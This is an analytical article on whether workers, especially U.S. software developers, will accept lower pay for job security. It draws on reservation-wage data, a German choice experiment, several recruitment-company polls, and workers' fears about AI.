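4 Corner Resources interprets the 2026 record as a risk premium, meaning that workers want more money to leave a stable job because leaving has become riskier. Chris Martin, an economist at the employer-review site Glassdoor, gave Business Insider a similar explanation, adding that someone with a good job may prefer to "wait and see" what AI does.

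That is plausible, but the series is poor evidence for it. The reservation wage rose faster between 2020 and 2023, a period that includes the hiring boom, than it has since. Workers can hold out for more money because they fear moving or because they expect good offers, and the average doesn't show which.

A worker's reservation wage, the lowest salary they would change jobs for, rises whenever their current pay does. Suppose a worker earning $80,000 would move for 5% more, or $84,000. If their salary later rises to $88,000 and they still want 5% more, their reservation wage rises by $8,400 to $92,400, although their attitude to risk hasn't changed. The gap between workers' reservation wages and their current pay would be a much better measure of that attitude.

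The series is also noisy. RSM's *Reservation wages decline as worker discontent grows* reported a fall in reservation wages in March 2025. The July 2026 figure is more than $10,000 higher than the March 2025 figure, so the latter must have been below about $78,400, which is less than in July 2024. Few people would take that fall as evidence that Americans had stopped worrying about their jobs that spring.

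A weak market can raise the reservation wage, the lowest pay a person would accept for a new job, of employed developers and lower that of unemployed ones. An average across both groups hides this difference.

### Experiments with imaginary jobs

*Willing to pay for security* (Datta, 2019) used a discrete choice experiment to study what workers want from a job. In this type of experiment, people read descriptions of jobs that differ in pay and conditions and say which they would take. This avoids a problem with real employment data, where strong candidates can distort the results by getting both high pay and security.

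A common version of the analysis assumes that the appeal of a job is

α ln w + βP,

where w is the wage and P is 1 for a permanent contract and 0 for a temporary one. The researcher estimates α and β, which measure how strongly pay and permanence affect people's choices. The share of pay a typical person would give up for a permanent contract is then

1 − e^(−β/α).

If β/α is 0.37, a worker would give up as much as 31% of their pay for a permanent job. They would be equally willing to take a temporary job at €3,000 a month or a permanent one at about €2,070.

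Papac tested eight job features besides pay in an experiment within a national survey in Germany. Workers would give up 31% of their wage for a permanent contract, 13% for good promotion prospects, 10% for a flexible schedule and 8% to avoid compulsory overtime. If people exaggerate all these values to a similar degree, the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages, and a permanent contract is still worth more than twice as much to them as good promotion prospects.

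### Why 31% doesn't apply to American developers

A permanent contract in Germany offers a different kind of security from a safer job in the United States. A German temporary contract ends on a set date unless the employer renews it. A permanent one has no end date, and after a qualifying period most employers need a legally valid reason to dismiss the worker. Most American developers already have jobs with no end date, but their employers can dismiss them for almost any reason, so they usually choose between jobs with a somewhat higher or lower chance of layoff.

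In the earlier illustrative example of a slack market, cutting the yearly layoff risk by 6 percentage points was worth 4.3% of salary. At that rate, the risk would have to fall by about 43 points for security to be worth 31%. No ordinary American employer could offer a reduction nearly that large, but it is a reasonable figure for someone whose temporary contract has an even chance of not being renewed. The German result could therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to how much salary a developer in Seattle would give up to work for a safer employer.

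The values people state in surveys can also be too high because choosing the permanent job doesn't change their actual salary. A short job description also draws attention to the contract, which people might give less weight in a real decision, when they also consider the commute, the manager and the work itself. Respondents may also assume that "permanent" implies things the researcher didn't intend, such as a well-run employer or easier access to a mortgage.

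In Carpenter and colleagues' laboratory market, where students could lose real earnings, the pay premium at the risky firm was too small to cover even the average loss. This is a reason to doubt that workers would give up as much pay for security as they say, although the stakes were too low to show that people don't care about layoffs. An experiment with American developers would need to state the layoff risk and severance at each job, because participants could interpret a vague promise of security in different ways.

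### Polls by recruitment and career companies

The most quoted polls come from companies that sell recruitment or career services, and two of these companies presented the results as advice for employers or recruiters. Monster's *Job Security Is Becoming A Retention Advantage For Employers* reports that 54% of 1,020 employed Americans surveyed on 17 July 2026 would take a pay cut for greater job security. Of all respondents, 26% would accept a cut of up to 5%, and 28% would accept 5% or more, including 11% who would accept more than 10%.

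Demand for security looks smaller in the detailed answers than in the headline. The average pay cut people would accept is about 3.6%, counting the 46% who would accept none. This assumes average cuts of 2.5% for those who chose up to 5%, 7.5% for those who chose between 5% and 10%, and 15% for those who chose more than 10%. The result is close to the 4.3% in the slack-market example, but the match is partly luck, because the question didn't specify how much safer the job would be.

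Monster also asked about things other than salary. Reduced bonuses were acceptable to 26%, fewer perks or benefits to 26%, less flexibility to 23% and higher health insurance costs to 17%, while 39% refused all of these. (Barth (2026), in *Employees will pay for job security, new data shows*, presents the first four figures as shares of those willing to make a trade. That can't be right, since each of those people must have chosen at least one option, and the four figures add up to only 92%.)

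The poll covers all industries, and there is no comparable poll from 2021 or 2022, so it can't show whether the slump made people more willing to take a pay cut. In a later Monster survey, though, many workers said they had looked for better-paid jobs because their pay hadn't kept up with living costs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Workers Say Pay Lags Living Costs as 93% Report Shortfall* (2026).

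*Tech Workers Forego Higher Salaries Amid Layoff Crisis* (O'Sullivan, 2023) reported in June 2023 on a survey of 7,322 technology workers by Blind, an online community for discussing employers. In the survey, 56% said they would accept a job with equal or lower pay if it met some other need. Of these, 45% gave the turbulent job market as their reason, or about a quarter of all respondents. The results are old, and the question did not separate people who would take a pay cut from those who would only move for the same salary.

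Blind also found that engineers in San Francisco, Seattle and New York expected 10% to 12% less pay than a year earlier. The drop is better evidence of a weak market than of a new willingness to trade pay for security, because an engineer who hears that offers have got worse will expect less money even from a risky employer.

### Plans to leave

Most technology workers say they expect to change employers within a year. *The 2026 Tech Staffing Playbook* (2026), from the technology job site Dice, reports that this share rose from 60% in 2023 to 67% in 2024 and 74% in 2025. The 2025 survey covered 1,159 Americans in November and December.

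These plans are a poor guide to how many workers will leave. For 74% of a group to leave within a year, nearly 11% of those remaining would have to leave every month, more than five times the national resignation rate. Some respondents may expect to be laid off rather than to resign, as 29% were worried about or expecting layoffs at their company. Dice wrote the report for staffing firms, which benefit from the idea that most technology workers are ready to move.

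The share of respondents actively looking for a job rose from 39% to 55% in a year, but only 41% felt confident of finding a good one, the same as the year before. Job stability rose from fourth to second among the reasons for changing employers, behind pay. This looks like the British pattern, in which fear of job loss makes people search, but burnout could also be a cause. About seven in ten of those who felt very burned out were looking for a new job, compared with less than half of those who weren't burned out.

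### Workers who fear AI

Fear of AI could make a developer more likely to leave a job or more likely to stay. Employed people in a University of Houston survey gave AI risk and job stability among their reasons for looking elsewhere (Click2Houston, *Cost of living, job stability, and AI risks are driving employed workers*, 2025). Other workers are "job-hugging", or clinging to their current jobs, because of AI, according to CBS News' *How lower-paid workers are getting their biggest pay raise in years* (2026).

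Changing jobs and staying put can both make sense. If AI threatens one employer's product or one kind of programming, moving elsewhere reduces the risk. If it threatens all developers about equally, moving offers no protection, and the developer loses the advantages of long service.

In Dice's survey, 63% of technology workers who don't specialise in AI thought it would eliminate more jobs than it created, almost double the share among AI specialists. They were also much less confident of finding a good new job. Yet the two groups were equally likely to plan to change jobs. The specialists may have been moving towards better offers while the others were trying to escape layoffs, so fear of AI could still have affected their plans.

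Dice didn't ask either group how much pay they would give up for a safer job. None of these studies estimates how much pay a lower layoff risk is worth to software engineers, whether the job market is strong or weak.
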